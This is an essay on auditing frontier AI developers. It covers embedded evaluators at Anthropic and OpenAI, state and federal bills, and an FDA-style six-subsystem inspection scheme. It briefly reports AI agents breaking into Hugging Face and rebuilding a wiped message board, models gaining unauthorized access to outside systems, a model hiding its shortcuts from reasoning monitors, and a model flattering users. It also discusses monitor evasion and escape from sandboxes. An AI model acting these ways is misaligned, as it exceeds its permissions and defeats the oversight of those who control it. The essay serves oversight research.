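Illinois law limits the incentive to promise little, because a developer's framework must cover the required topics and the developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must do so publicly. Auditors could use their recommendations to list every promise that is too vague to test. They would also need to read the exceptions closely. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards under certain conditions if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards.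 If OpenAI met those conditions, an auditor would have to report that it had complied, even though its models had become less safe.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would examine the company as a whole, checking whether it keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess its training processes as well as its finished models.

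Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want to work inside a company. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have used the model internally for months. Much of the risk also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. Tests of a final version could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

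In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun this work. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, though the company can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

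Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Both see a company's ordinary work every day instead of making visits it can prepare for. But a bank examiner has legal powers and works for a government that the bank can't dismiss. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has also acknowledged connections that might require an accountant to give up an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research center with some of them.

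These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator, but not to giving it access, because an evaluator without legal power can still find a fault and tell the public. The comparison also leaves out that bank examiners combine their findings on different parts of a bank into one rating, and METR has no equivalent.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched the pledge on September 12. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that trade secrets would reach competitors. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time.

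Under such a bar, an auditor who has seen only one AI developer would have little to compare it with, whereas an FDA investigator who has seen many laboratories has a good idea of what a normal one looks like. METR now works with both companies, so it can build up some of this experience as an organization even if each employee sees only one of them.

On November 16, OpenAI announced its agreements with four organizations. The first three rows of the table are based on the scopes and terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The last row is based on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

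| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; monitoring systems; researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its researchers work inside OpenAI | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |
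| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitors planned | Samples of the run's model versions, outputs and monitoring records | Subject to OpenAI's redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests; many transcripts | One report, with no results about internal-only models |

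Apollo's team of six has four months for its assessment at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes OpenAI's program as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz agrees that the program falls short but welcomes it because OpenAI let the assessors in voluntarily.

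The assessors also vary in their independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. Such work may be useful to OpenAI, but it isn't really an audit.

Two of the publication terms could hide the sort of fault an auditor most wants to find. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Before the GPT-4o update, the best warning came from testers who said the model felt slightly off. To publish a remark like that, an assessor would have to find it in a record or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the audit's conclusions, but couldn't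 report what the tester had said.

The other term bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found faults like those of GPT-6.1 Astra in another unreleased model, it could not tell the public about them, although its full report goes to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

Redactions will also remove some of the evidence. Apollo's terms do not let OpenAI ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable, and both Apollo and Transluce may say how redactions affected their conclusions. A reader who learns that OpenAI removed the evidence for a reassuring conclusion can at least give that conclusion less weight.

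### A fault between two scopes

Three of the four assessors look at training in some way, and several look at how OpenAI detects misbehavior. This overlap is useful because Apollo may notice something in a training run that METR missed. But none of the four has a stated task of checking how OpenAI protects its model weights from theft, how it vets customers, or who can stop a release, so the four assessments together don't amount to an audit of the company.

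Faults can also lie between two areas that assessors do examine. Suppose OpenAI repeated Google's training mistake in a medium-sized run, so that a model learned to leave its shortcuts out of its reasoning, and staff then used that model's answers to train the largest model. METR might sample the largest run and find few suspicious passages in the reasoning. Transluce might review a test that relies on reading the reasoning and find it well designed. Both findings may be accurate, but the test would miss many shortcuts because of a fault in a run that neither assessor examined.

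Apollo has the best chance of noticing this, because OpenAI is giving it records of training interventions and it will study whether reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. But Apollo is looking for attempts to subvert controls, and a shortcut on a coding task might not count as one. Someone would have to start from Transluce's finding that the test depends on written reasoning and ask whether any earlier training run had taught a model to write less of it.

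The Safety and Security Committee could do this. It will receive Transluce's complete findings, and Transluce can bring disputes about access or redactions to it. But board members probably don't have time to compare training records, and Transluce's published terms include nothing about sharing findings with the other assessors. Letting the four assessors read each other's full reports would be a fairly easy improvement, since all four already work under confidentiality rules. Brundage and colleagues' lead auditor would have this job by default.

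METR's wider access at Anthropic makes gaps less likely there, because the same team can trace a fault found in a test back to the training that caused it. METR's mandate covers safety practices and commitments as well as models. But a team of six can't examine everything at a large developer. If SecureBio found a fault in a model's biological safeguards, someone would still have to decide whether METR should look for the cause.

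### What the assessors have published

The assessments at OpenAI have barely begun, and Apollo's and Transluce's terms both run into 2027. METR has published more about Anthropic, including an unfavorable finding from before METR had employee-like access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report that rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. METR did not think the section adequately supported that conclusion. Anthropic had given METR non-public material for the review, so developers do sometimes let critics see their evidence.

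The review covered one argument about one kind of risk. METR designed its assessment of four developers that spring to be broader. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the assessment as "entity-based rather than model-specific," and METR plans to repeat it periodically instead of waiting for each release. In that respect, it is more like a routine factory inspection than a test of a new product.

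The first report from inside Anthropic came out on November 5. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, had worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

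The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, which METR found had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The report is relevant to how often Anthropic's safeguards should be checked, but it doesn't establish whether they work, because METR was measuring speed. If a developer now progresses twice as fast as it used to, as much changes between annual audits as once changed between audits two years apart. Illinois auditors who return in 2029 might find that the safeguards in the 2028 report protected models the company no longer uses.

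The report is also an early test of the publication terms. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. This is plausible, since evidence about how a company accelerates its research consists largely of trade secrets. But the right was much broader than the narrow redactions Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, perhaps because METR had started work in August under older terms.

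METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see where evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what that evidence showed. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert who saw it might therefore have reached a different conclusion.

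### Evaluators with a legal right to be there

Members of Congress have proposed two ways to make outside checks less dependent on the developers. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. Under the draft, large developers would hire private auditors licensed and overseen by the government. Licensing could keep out auditors who are incompetent or too deferential to developers, but the developer would still be the client.

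The SAFE AI Act, a later discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models. The evaluators would resemble bank examiners much more than METR's team does, because a developer could not end the arrangement when it disliked a report. They could also refer a serious fault to someone with the power to act on it.

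The draft would not override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, evaluators on that schedule would have arrived in about June 2028, five months after the Illinois requirement begins. They would also need criteria for deciding when a developer's testing or security had failed, and a legal right of access does not provide those.

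## A six-part inspection scheme for an AI developer

Inspectors with a legal right to enter an AI developer's premises would still need to know how to recognize a failed subsystem. The FDA gives investigators who inspect drug makers a list of serious faults for each of the six subsystems. Nobody seems to have published similar lists for AI developers, so the scheme below is an illustration adapted from the FDA's text, and no regulator or auditor uses it.

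Most earlier comparisons between the two industries concern the approval of new products. The AI Now Institute (2024) argued that approval before sale is potentially the most powerful stage of regulation, because companies then have the most reason to comply. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out an approval process for AI models, based mainly on US aircraft certification. The closest to a mapping between the industries is *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024) by mxschons, a physician who has worked in clinical trials. It matches the first batch of a drug substance with a model's first weights, and turning the substance into a finished drug with attaching a user interface, but it gives no counterpart for clinical trials.

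These comparisons follow one product from first idea to market, whereas an inspection by subsystems examines the company behind all the products. Subsystem inspection is closer to the position of the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, which argued that a US law on frontier AI should apply to large developers as companies, rather than to models or uses.

### The six subsystems and their failures

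| Drug maker | AI developer | What an auditor would examine | What would put it out of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Safety assurance and release authority | Release decisions and objections to them; incident investigations; approvals of changes | Repeatedly closing incidents without finding the cause; repeatedly making changes without the required approval; never checking the other five subsystems |
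| Facilities and equipment | Computing infrastructure and security | Access to model weights; isolation of test environments; records of chip use | Repeatedly leaving weights open to staff who don't need them; never testing whether a model can get out of a sealed environment; heavy chip use that nobody can explain |
| Materials | Training data and outside models | Sources and filtering of data; checks on suppliers; records of which data went into which model | Using data that failed the developer's own filters; repeatedly losing track of where data came from |
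| Production | Training and later modification | Training records; what graders reward and can see; each model's descent from earlier ones | Repeatedly changing rewards or penalties without review; never checking how a change affected behavior; missing records for models in use |
| Packaging and labeling | Deployment settings, usage rules and published documentation | Instructions, filters, tools and permissions on every live version; what customers read about them | Live settings that repeatedly differ from the approved ones; documentation that describes another version |
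| Laboratory control | Evaluations and monitoring | Test methods; raw outputs; which version staff tested; how much the monitors miss | Repeatedly testing a version that users don't get; repeatedly leaving out bad results; never measuring the monitors' catch rate |

As with drug makers, a subsystem is out of control when the company can't give adequate assurance that the subsystem does its job, even if no model has escaped human control or harmed anyone.

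Some of the FDA's checks carry over almost unchanged to AI developers. A drug packager must account for every label it issues and clear old labels off the line before the next product arrives. According to the FDA, investigators examine both practices. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly compare approved settings with those on the live servers. Besides instructions, filters and tools, Brundage and colleagues list settings such as the product's memory, its monitoring thresholds and the rules that decide which of several models answers a question.

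In the laboratory, FDA investigators check whether summaries match the raw data and whether the firm has data it didn't use. The second check is especially useful for AI, because AI tests are easy to repeat. Suppose a model fails a safety test in 60% of runs. If staff run the test five times and report only the best result, the model has a 92% chance of appearing to pass (1 − 0.6⁵). An auditor should therefore ask for every run, including any that staff say they abandoned for technical reasons.

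The match is weaker for computing infrastructure. A drug maker's rules on buildings and equipment mainly guard against accidents, such as residue from the last batch, while a data center has to withstand thieves and sometimes the developer's own models. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* makes a broader version of this objection: drug development has no good way of dealing with people who would use a product to harm others, so the AI industry must look elsewhere for help with deliberate abuse. One obvious place to look is penetration testing. Auditors could hire people to try to steal the weights, and could give a capable model the chance to leave a sealed environment. Even if these attempts failed, that would be weaker evidence than a clean swab from a mixing tank, because a better-funded thief might succeed.

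No law gives anyone at an AI developer the powers of a drug maker's quality unit, so an auditor of safety assurance would have to establish what the safety staff can actually do. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that an authority to stop a release is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. It treats the number of decisions that changed after a challenge as more informative than the number of stops, and calls for records of the decisions that come before a release, such as which incidents staff classed as minor. Auditors could collect all of this fairly easily, but a low number of changed decisions could mean either that the safety staff are weak or that the proposals were good.

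### Where research ends and production begins

In a drug factory, production staff make the tablets and laboratory staff test them. At an AI developer, making and testing are harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, the grader's scores change the model, so the grader is like a laboratory instrument in the middle of the production line. Staff can also later turn an evaluation into a training exercise.

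A grader belongs to training if its score is used to change the model, and a test belongs to evaluations if its score helps people decide something, such as whether to release the model. Under this rule, Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning was a training fault, although it damaged the monitoring. A test used for both purposes belongs to both subsystems, and the auditor should treat it with suspicion, because a model trained on a test can improve its score without behaving better elsewhere.

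Deciding when an experiment becomes production is harder. Makers of active ingredients face a similar question, because their work begins with ordinary chemicals and ends with a drug. The firm chooses where production begins, and the FDA tells investigators to review the firm's reasons. Controls then tighten from the early steps to the final purification. An AI developer could likewise declare that production begins when a training run exceeds a certain size, or when its results will feed into a model that staff or customers will use. Before that point, researchers could try small ideas without paperwork.

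This leaves a risk that chemistry mostly avoids, because a later purification step can remove an early impurity, while a behavior that a model learns early may survive every later stage. Some experiments are also dangerous in themselves. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal training and evaluation, when a developer might well have said that production had not begun. The auditor should therefore cover any experiment in which a capable model has tools and a possible route to the internet, whatever the developer calls it.

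### Auditing without binding rules or a specification

AI developers have no equivalent of the CGMP rules. Makers of active ingredients have no detailed rules either, and when the FDA recommends action against one, it cites only the statute. The nearest equivalent for AI developers is a legal duty to follow their own safety frameworks, which applies in California and, from January 2027, in New York and Illinois. But an auditor who finds nine live versions with the wrong settings can call this a violation only if the developer's framework mentions settings.

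Until the law is more specific, the developer and the auditor could agree on the table of failures in a contract before the audit starts. The auditor would then list violations of the framework separately from other failures, so that readers could tell a broken legal duty from a bad practice. Anthropic and OpenAI already hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificates cover model development as well as products. But according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, audits under that standard check whether management processes exist, so a certificate could save an auditor some reading but wouldn't show that the processes work.

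A contract can't bind a developer that refuses to sign it, and the developers with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group ARI, would have the federal government set binding safety standards for each developer's framework. That would solve the legal problem if Congress adopted it, but someone would still have to write the standards.

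The lack of an agreed product specification may be harder to fix. A tablet has a stated dose, limits on its impurities and a list of approved uses, but a general-purpose model has nothing comparable. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives the difficulty of defining the regulated product as one reason FDA-style approval might suit frontier AI poorly.

*Certified Safe* suggests a way around this. While a model is in training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for it, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. Auditors could use a voluntary version. Before testing starts, the developer would write down the model's intended uses, what it must never do, how often it may fail, and which settings the limits apply to. The auditor would keep a dated copy so that nobody could change the pass mark after seeing the results. Design control already requires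 much the same of device makers. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, also takes intended use as one of its starting points.

For the worst dangers, a precise specification may cost too much to test. mxschons gives the example of showing, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 teams of a certain skill could get dangerous help from a model. About 3,000 teams would have to try and all fail, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 5%. If each team spent $1 million, the test would cost $3 billion. Developers can run thousands of cheap automated tests, but for attacks by skilled, well-funded people, the specification will have to rely on weaker evidence.

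The specification will also miss uses that nobody thought of. mxschons would deal with this by narrowing what models can do, for example by training one only on code. That would make testing much easier, but models sell partly because they can do almost anything.

### A model that keeps changing

A drug maker validates a process and then repeats it, often for years, but AI developers revise their models and settings so frequently that customers may be using a different version by the time an auditor has written up the one inspected.

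Drug makers also change their materials and processes, and the FDA has rules for these changes. A firm keeps validating its process for making an active ingredient for as long as it makes the ingredient. Its laboratory has to reassess the impurities after any change that could affect them, such as a new source of raw materials. Some manufacturers also have approved "established conditions", features of the product or process that they can't change without reporting the change to the regulator. If an inspection raises serious doubts about how such a firm manages changes, the FDA considers what this means for the conditions it approved.

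A developer could draw up a similar list for each product, covering the model's weights, instructions, filters and tools, and whatever the model may do without asking. For some settings, the list would give a tested range. If staff had tested a filter at a strict and a loose setting, engineers could move it between the two and would only have to log the change. Anything outside the range would need approval and a new test. Most daily changes would then take little work, so staff would have less reason to look for ways around the approval process, as they tend to do when it is slow.

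Larger changes need something like the design control that device inspectors examine. The developer would state what the change is for, test it in realistic use, and have someone who didn't work on it review the results. The final test has to include all the changes together, because changes that look harmless alone can do damage in combination, as they did in the GPT-4o update that made OpenAI's model flatter users. Device inspections treat design control and change control as separate subsystems, but here both belong under safety assurance, because the auditor covers that subsystem at every visit. Each time, the auditor would also follow at least one risky change from the first proposal through training and testing to the complaints that followed.

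The number of changes remains a problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and the person who approves a change may not have read it. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits". An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to the training method, and the people responsible for it have to explain it without help from AI, though they don't have to explain the model's behavior beyond what the industry understands. If they fail, they stop developing that work and hold back any release that depends on it until they can explain it. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything until it fixes the problem.

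This would fit well into the training subsystem, and it might have exposed Purolea, whose staff didn't know what their AI-written procedures had left out. But people can fully understand a change and still be wrong about its effects, and a model that behaves well at both ends of a tested range may misbehave in the middle. There is also no consensus, according to Brundage and colleagues, on how large a change in a model's abilities should void an earlier audit.

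### Use inside the company

Unlike tablets sitting in a factory's warehouse, an AI model can do harm before the developer has sold anything, because staff use it inside the company and let it act on real computers during training. Bodkin and colleagues point out that recent high-profile incidents involved models the public couldn't yet use, so rules that apply only at public release would have missed them. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned use inside the company among five major challenges for its own approval process.

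CGMP also applies to drugs in clinical trials and drugs awaiting approval, so FDA investigators can inspect before a product goes on sale. An equivalent rule for AI would treat a model's first real work inside the company as a release. Someone with the authority to refuse would have to approve the release, and the model would need a list of approved settings and a working monitor. The same requirements would apply to a training run that gives the model tools and a network connection.

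Internal use also produces less of the kind of evidence the FDA relies on. FDA investigators get many of their leads from complaints, and *Beyond Training* (2026) uses the reporting of drug side effects as one template for monitoring AI after release. A model used only inside the company has no customers to complain about it. Early signs of a problem are more likely to be odd log entries, which are easy to ignore. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. When the company wiped the agents' message board and restarted the evaluations, the agents built a new one within days.

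Auditors are unlikely to find such incidents by sampling transcripts. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. If each case took up one transcript, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 97% chance of missing all four. An auditor would do better to check how the developer searches its transcripts, perhaps by planting a few fake incidents to see whether the search finds them.

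None of this works for a model the auditor doesn't know about. Records of chip use could expose a large secret project, but probably not a small team that gives an existing model more freedom than anyone approved.

### How much each audit should cover

| Type of audit | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Every quarter that has no full audit | Safety assurance, at least two other subsystems, and one risky change from proposal to use |
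| Full | Once a year, and after any of the changes listed below | All six subsystems |
| For-cause | After a serious incident or an insider's report, or to check a promised repair | Safety assurance and the subsystem where the problem appeared, then wherever the evidence leads |

These rules are stricter than the FDA's because auditors have only a few frontier AI developers to cover. In a year with one full audit and three routine ones, the routine audits have six slots for the five optional subsystems, enough to cover each at least once. The auditor should choose the subsystems without telling the developer in advance, or staff will know which records to tidy.

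A quarterly schedule roughly matches the pace of major model releases. A visiting firm would find it hard to keep, since Brundage and colleagues expect even a moderately thorough audit to take months. A permanent team inside the developer, like METR's at Anthropic, could keep it more easily, but would probably need more than six people.

Within each subsystem, the auditor should start with the models most likely to cause trouble. These include the most capable model in internal use, the version with the weakest filters, and any model with unusually broad permissions. FDA investigators similarly start with difficult drugs and newly approved ones.

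Under this scheme, the contract for a for-cause audit would let the auditor follow the evidence into any subsystem. METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in had a fixed scope, which a for-cause audit should not have.

One typical reason for a full FDA inspection is a change that creates a new risk of cross-contamination between products. The other, new technology or equipment, would apply to a frontier AI developer nearly all the time, so auditors need a narrower list of the changes most likely to make earlier findings obsolete:

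- A model reaches a danger threshold in the developer's safety framework.
- Training begins to use a new source that could pass faults from one model to another, such as a different model's answers or grades.
- Models gain the power to do something that used to need a person's approval, such as starting training runs or editing the code that monitors them.
- The model weights move to a new data center or to another company.
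- The people who can stop a release lose that authority, or someone else takes it over.

Training a model on another model's answers is the AI version of cross-contamination, since the new model may pick up the other's undesirable behaviors. A new release that meets none of the five conditions would wait for the next routine audit.

The auditor could learn about these changes through ARI's proposal that developers disclose material changes within four business days, which would be fast enough. But the developer would decide what counts as material, at least at first, so the auditor should compare the disclosures with the developer's change log at every visit.

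### An invented audit

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent that can edit and delete its customers' files. A routine audit begins in May. The auditor plans to cover safety assurance, computing infrastructure and training data.

The incident log lists 46 incidents closed since November, and 31 of them have no recorded cause. In one, from March 12, a customer asked the agent to tidy a folder and it deleted 1,100 files. Support staff restored the files from a backup and closed the incident the next day as "resolved", although nobody had asked why the agent deleted them.

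The auditor asks about this because the product is supposed to check with the user before it deletes anything. The change log shows that on February 26, an engineer switched off the confirmation step for 12 large customers who found it annoying. The developer's own rules require the safety team's approval for any change that lets the agent do more without asking. The engineer had filed this change as minor, so the safety team never saw it.

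Deployment settings weren't in the plan, but the auditor now adds them and compares all 40 live versions with the approved list. Nine don't match. The developer objects that seven of the differences are trivial, such as the wording of a greeting. The auditor agrees, but points out that nobody at the company knew about any of the nine until that morning.

The developer then produces a reassuring test result. On March 3, after the confirmation step had been turned off, the evaluation team gave the agent 1,000 tasks, and it wrongly deleted files in only two of them. The auditor asks for the raw outputs and finds the agent repeatedly asking for permission to delete, so the team can't have tested the version that the 12 customers were using. It had built its test copy from the approved list, where the confirmation step was still on.

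The auditor has the test repeated with the live settings, and the agent wrongly deletes files in 38 of the 1,000 tasks, 19 times as many as before. The weights are the same in both tests, so a change in training can't explain the difference. The auditor therefore doesn't inspect the rest of the training subsystem, but adds evaluations to the audit. There the auditor finds that in six of the last 20 pre-release tests, the team had used settings that customers never got.

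The head of evaluations correctly objects that the team followed its written procedure every time, but that procedure was to copy the approved list without checking it against the live product. FDA investigators check that a laboratory tests the correct samples, because careful tests of the wrong ones provide no assurance about the product.

This developer might have passed a checklist audit, because it had an incident log, a rule about approvals, and a test result dated after the change.

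The auditor finds no serious faults in computing infrastructure or training data. The report says that the audit checked only one point about training, so nobody should read it as clearing that subsystem. It finds the other three out of control:

- **Safety assurance**, because staff closed 31 of 46 incidents without a cause and had no way of noticing when an engineer bypassed the safety team.
- **Deployment settings**, because nine of 40 live versions differed from the approved list without anyone knowing.
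- **Evaluations**, because six of 20 tests didn't use the settings that customers got.

The auditor had to judge in each case whether the failures formed a pattern. An auditor who found one mismatched version and one mistaken test, both with known causes and both promptly fixed, should have reported two faults and passed both subsystems.

The developer switches the confirmation step back on the same afternoon and agrees to repeat the six tests. Under the FDA's rule, one failed subsystem is enough to find the whole company out of control, and this developer has three. The verdict therefore also covers the company's popular chatbot, which is tested by the same evaluation team and has its incidents recorded in the same log. The chatbot's managers think this is unfair, since its settings matched the approved list exactly.

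## From one failed subsystem to a verdict on the whole company

In its verdict on the chatbot, the auditor predicts that a company whose overseer is failing probably has other faults, and applies a rule that the company fails whether or not anyone finds them. The prediction can be tested with evidence about firms, but whether the rule is sensible also depends on the consequences of a wrong verdict.

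### From the quality unit to production

Suppose, using invented numbers, that production is out of control at 100 of 1,000 drug makers. The quality unit is failing at 70 of those 100 firms and at 90 of the other 900. An inspector who finds a failing quality unit is therefore at one of 160 firms, and production is out of control at 70 of them. The finding raises the chance that production is out of control from 10% to about 44%.

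This is an application of Bayes' rule. If Q means that the quality unit is failing and F means that production is out of control, then

P(F | Q) = P(Q | F) P(F) / [P(Q | F) P(F) + P(Q | not F) P(not F)].

The answer depends heavily on how much the failure rate of the quality unit differs between the two groups of firms. If the quality unit is failing at 30% of the firms with bad production and at 20% of the others, finding a failed quality unit raises the chance of bad production only to 30/210, or about 14%. An inspector with a full schedule could reasonably ignore an increase that small.

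Finding a sound quality unit lowers the estimated chance of bad production to 3.6% in the first example, but only to 8.9% in the second. The FDA's shortest inspections rely on this inference because they leave four subsystems uninspected.

Investigators can also reason in the other direction. In the first example, 16% of all firms have a failing quality unit, but 70% of the firms with bad production do. The investigators at Intas reasoned this way when faults in the laboratory led them to doubt the quality unit.

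Even in the first example, though, 90 of the 160 firms with a failing quality unit have sound production. A failing quality unit is a good reason to inspect production, but not to assume that production has failed too.

### Why faults might occur together

Bad management is the most obvious reason that subsystems tend to fail together. Suppose that one firm in ten is badly managed and that each of its six subsystems has a 32% chance of being out of control, compared with 2% at every other firm. The average across all firms is 5%. But once an auditor finds one subsystem out of control, the chance that any other is too rises to about 21%. In this example, the chance rises because the firm is probably one of the badly managed ones, not because one fault causes another.

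Deadline pressure can have the same effect. A launch date that leaves testers three days instead of ten may also lead engineers to skip a review and security staff to postpone a repair.

The overseeing unit matters because it affects how long faults last. Suppose a production line runs well for 24 months, on average, before a fault occurs. If the quality unit has the fault repaired in a month, the line is faulty 4% of the time (1/25). If nobody is checking and the fault lasts a year, the line is faulty 33% of the time (12/36), even though it still runs well for an average of 24 months between faults.

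At AI developers, a shared model may be another common cause of failure. If the same model writes training code, reviews changes and monitors other models, one weakness in it could damage three subsystems at once.

Faults are less likely to occur together when subsystems have different managers, suppliers and specialists. Incentives can also differ between subsystems. A developer loses money if someone steals its model weights, but outsiders bear much of the harm from poor safety tests, so a selfish company might guard its weights carefully and test its models badly. Subsystems also compete for the same budget, so improving one can weaken another.

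A failure in one subsystem is stronger evidence of problems in some subsystems than in others. If managers overrule testers, for example, an auditor has good reason to doubt the release tests but much less reason to doubt the locks at the data center.

### What inspections have predicted

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) tested whether FDA inspections of medical device plants predict later recalls. The study used data on 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2000 to 2006, and adjusted for factors such as a plant's recent recalls and number of products. It estimated the "hazard" of a recall, roughly the rate at which recalls occur.

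Inspection results did predict recalls. In one version of the model Ball and colleagues used, plants with the worst classification, official action indicated (OAI), had about 1.5 times the recall hazard of plants where the FDA found nothing to act on. The device study looks more like the second invented example above, in which firms with a failing quality unit were 1.6 times as likely as the rest to have bad production, than the first, in which they were about 12 times as likely.

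That comparison is loose because recalls measure quality imperfectly. A firm often has to notice a fault before it can recall a product, so a firm with a failing quality unit may recall too few products. This would make inspections look less predictive than they are.

Inspection results became unreliable when the same investigator kept returning to a plant. The recall hazard was also 21% higher after an investigator's second consecutive visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third, whatever the investigator concluded. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), Ball attributes this to a risk of complacency. Ball and colleagues found no sign that the FDA had been sending investigators back to plants with worse results. When someone else had inspected the plant in between, a returning investigator was associated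 with a lower hazard.

This is a warning for resident evaluators, who see the same AI developer every day. A developer could rotate them, or bring in a second team now and then, without losing all the knowledge the residents have built up.

In its annual quality report for 2022, the FDA found a continuing correlation between low inspection scores and potential recalls, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA releases analysis on drug product quality in 2022*. But inspectors also miss serious problems. KFF Health News' *Tainted Drugs* found 65 plants that had recalled nearly 300 products within a year of passing an inspection. One Florida plant passed while making products contaminated with bacteria. To calculate an error rate, researchers would also need to know how many plants passed and had no recall.

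Inspections also go out of date. A study of FDA drug inspections from 2012 through 2022, led by the economist Emily Cuddy and described by RAPS, found that compliance was worse after longer gaps between inspections. If a factory's compliance slips over a few years, an AI developer's could slip much faster because the developer changes its products far more often, though the study can't show how much faster.

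We learn less about accuracy from government audits of the inspection program. The health department's inspector general evaluated FDA inspections of generic drug makers in a 2015 report, *FDA Has Made Progress on Oversight and Inspections of Manufacturers*. The agency's inspections before approving a drug rose from 169 in 2011 to 271 in 2013, according to RAPS, while the share of firms that had to take action stayed at 6–7%. In 2019, congressional investigators found that inspections of foreign drug makers had fallen in recent years, according to Bloomberg's *Drug-Plant Inspections Ebbed as Tainted Pills Flowed to U.S*. These figures show how much the FDA inspected and what it decided, but not whether those decisions were right. The share could have stayed at 6–7% because firms weren't changing or because inspectors were deciding out of habit.

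All of this evidence concerns a firm's overall result. Inferring the condition of one subsystem from that of another requires different data, collected by inspectors who examine every subsystem at many firms and record each fault under every subsystem it applies to.

That would be hard to collect for AI, because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose a survey of 12 companies found that three had failing safety assurance, and that evaluations were also failing at two of those three (67%) and at two of the other nine (22%). That difference would be weak evidence of a link, because if the four evaluation failures had fallen at random among the 12 companies, at least two would have landed in the group of three about 24% of the time. For now, auditors will learn more from tracing how one fault led to another, as Google did with the penalty it had accidentally applied to a model's written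 reasoning.

### How harsh the one-failure rule is

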